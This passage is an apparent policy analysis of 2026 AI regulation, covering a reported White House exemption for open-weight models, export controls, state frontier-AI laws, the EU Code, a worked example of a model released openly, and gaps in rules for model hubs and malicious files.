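Officials finished the details of the White House's AI vetting program in August. Three unnamed people told POLITICO that the program would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The White House had not published the program by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not confirm the exemption.

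If the report is right, the program leaves out the models that would benefit most from early testing. The government can ask a company to fix a hosted model after release, but its last chance to do so for an open model is in the weeks before release. The exemption makes more sense if officials believe that open models are far enough behind closed ones to add little danger, though that argument weakens as the gap narrows.

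The government has also used compulsory powers. A letter from the commerce secretary imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the letter barred access by all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. The government could therefore restrict a hosted model immediately without a new AI law. RUSI contrasts the secret criteria in the June 2 order with the EU's published law, which gives the AI Office power to demand documents and evaluate models.

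Export rules generally don't cover information that anyone can obtain, so they are poorly suited to controlling open weights. A January 2025 US regulation would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open ones, much as the EU Code does. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the regulation.

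In September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it too is voluntary (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December 2025, the administration also issued an executive order meant to protect companies from varying state laws (White House (2026), in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). The order can't repeal a state law by itself, so California and New York can enforce theirs unless Congress or a court intervenes.

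### One model, first private and then open

Suppose a California company with $2 billion in revenue and an office in New York has signed the EU Code and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It uses the model privately from January 2027 and publishes the weights on July 1. None of the rules change in the meantime.

| | January to June | On release | After July 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Protect the weights; report a theft within five days | Have judged the risks acceptable; give the AI Office a full report | Stop protecting these weights; keep monitoring risks and reporting serious incidents |
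| California | Follow the published security plan; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Publish a summary of the risk assessments | Report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York | The same, with an ownership statement on file | The same | Report critical incidents within 72 hours |

The federal program might also invite the developer to share the model by June 1. But if the program exempts open models, officials would have to decide whether a model that is private in May but due for open release in July counts as open.

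If a rival publishes a stronger open model in April, the company's model becomes exempt from the Code's security commitment three months early. Article 55 has no such exemption, so the company would be relying on the Code's interpretation of the law. California and New York would still expect the company to follow its published plan until July.

The company may also keep a version that it doesn't publish, as Moonshot did with one of Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts to its hacking skills. A company that had signed the Code would have to keep protecting such a version after July 1, unless another public model surpassed it. The two state laws would still apply to it too, since its weights remain unreleased.

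### Hubs and harmful files

These rules apply to developers, but many of the failures in shared machine learning happen on hubs or in files from people too small to regulate. Companies that only host other people's models are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California defines the term the same way. Neither law would have required Hugging Face to isolate the servers that processed strangers' datasets.

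Broader cybersecurity rules may fill part of this gap in Europe. The EU's NIS2 directive requires larger cloud providers to manage security risks and report serious incidents, and it may cover the computing services that a hub sells. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that sell software to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and to inform affected users. Its reporting duties were due to start in September 2026 and most of its other duties in December 2027. But according to its preamble, merely hosting software in an open repository does not count as putting it on the market. It is also unclear whether a file containing only weights is software under that law.

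Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that sells a hospital a program containing a malicious model may have to warn the hospital. A hub that hosted the same model for free, or a volunteer who uploaded it, probably wouldn't have to warn the people who downloaded it. Similarly, privacy law may require the doctoral student's hospital to tell patients that she published lines from their letters. But the clinic that downloaded her model would probably have to learn of the problem some other way, and without gated access she has no list of who has a copy.
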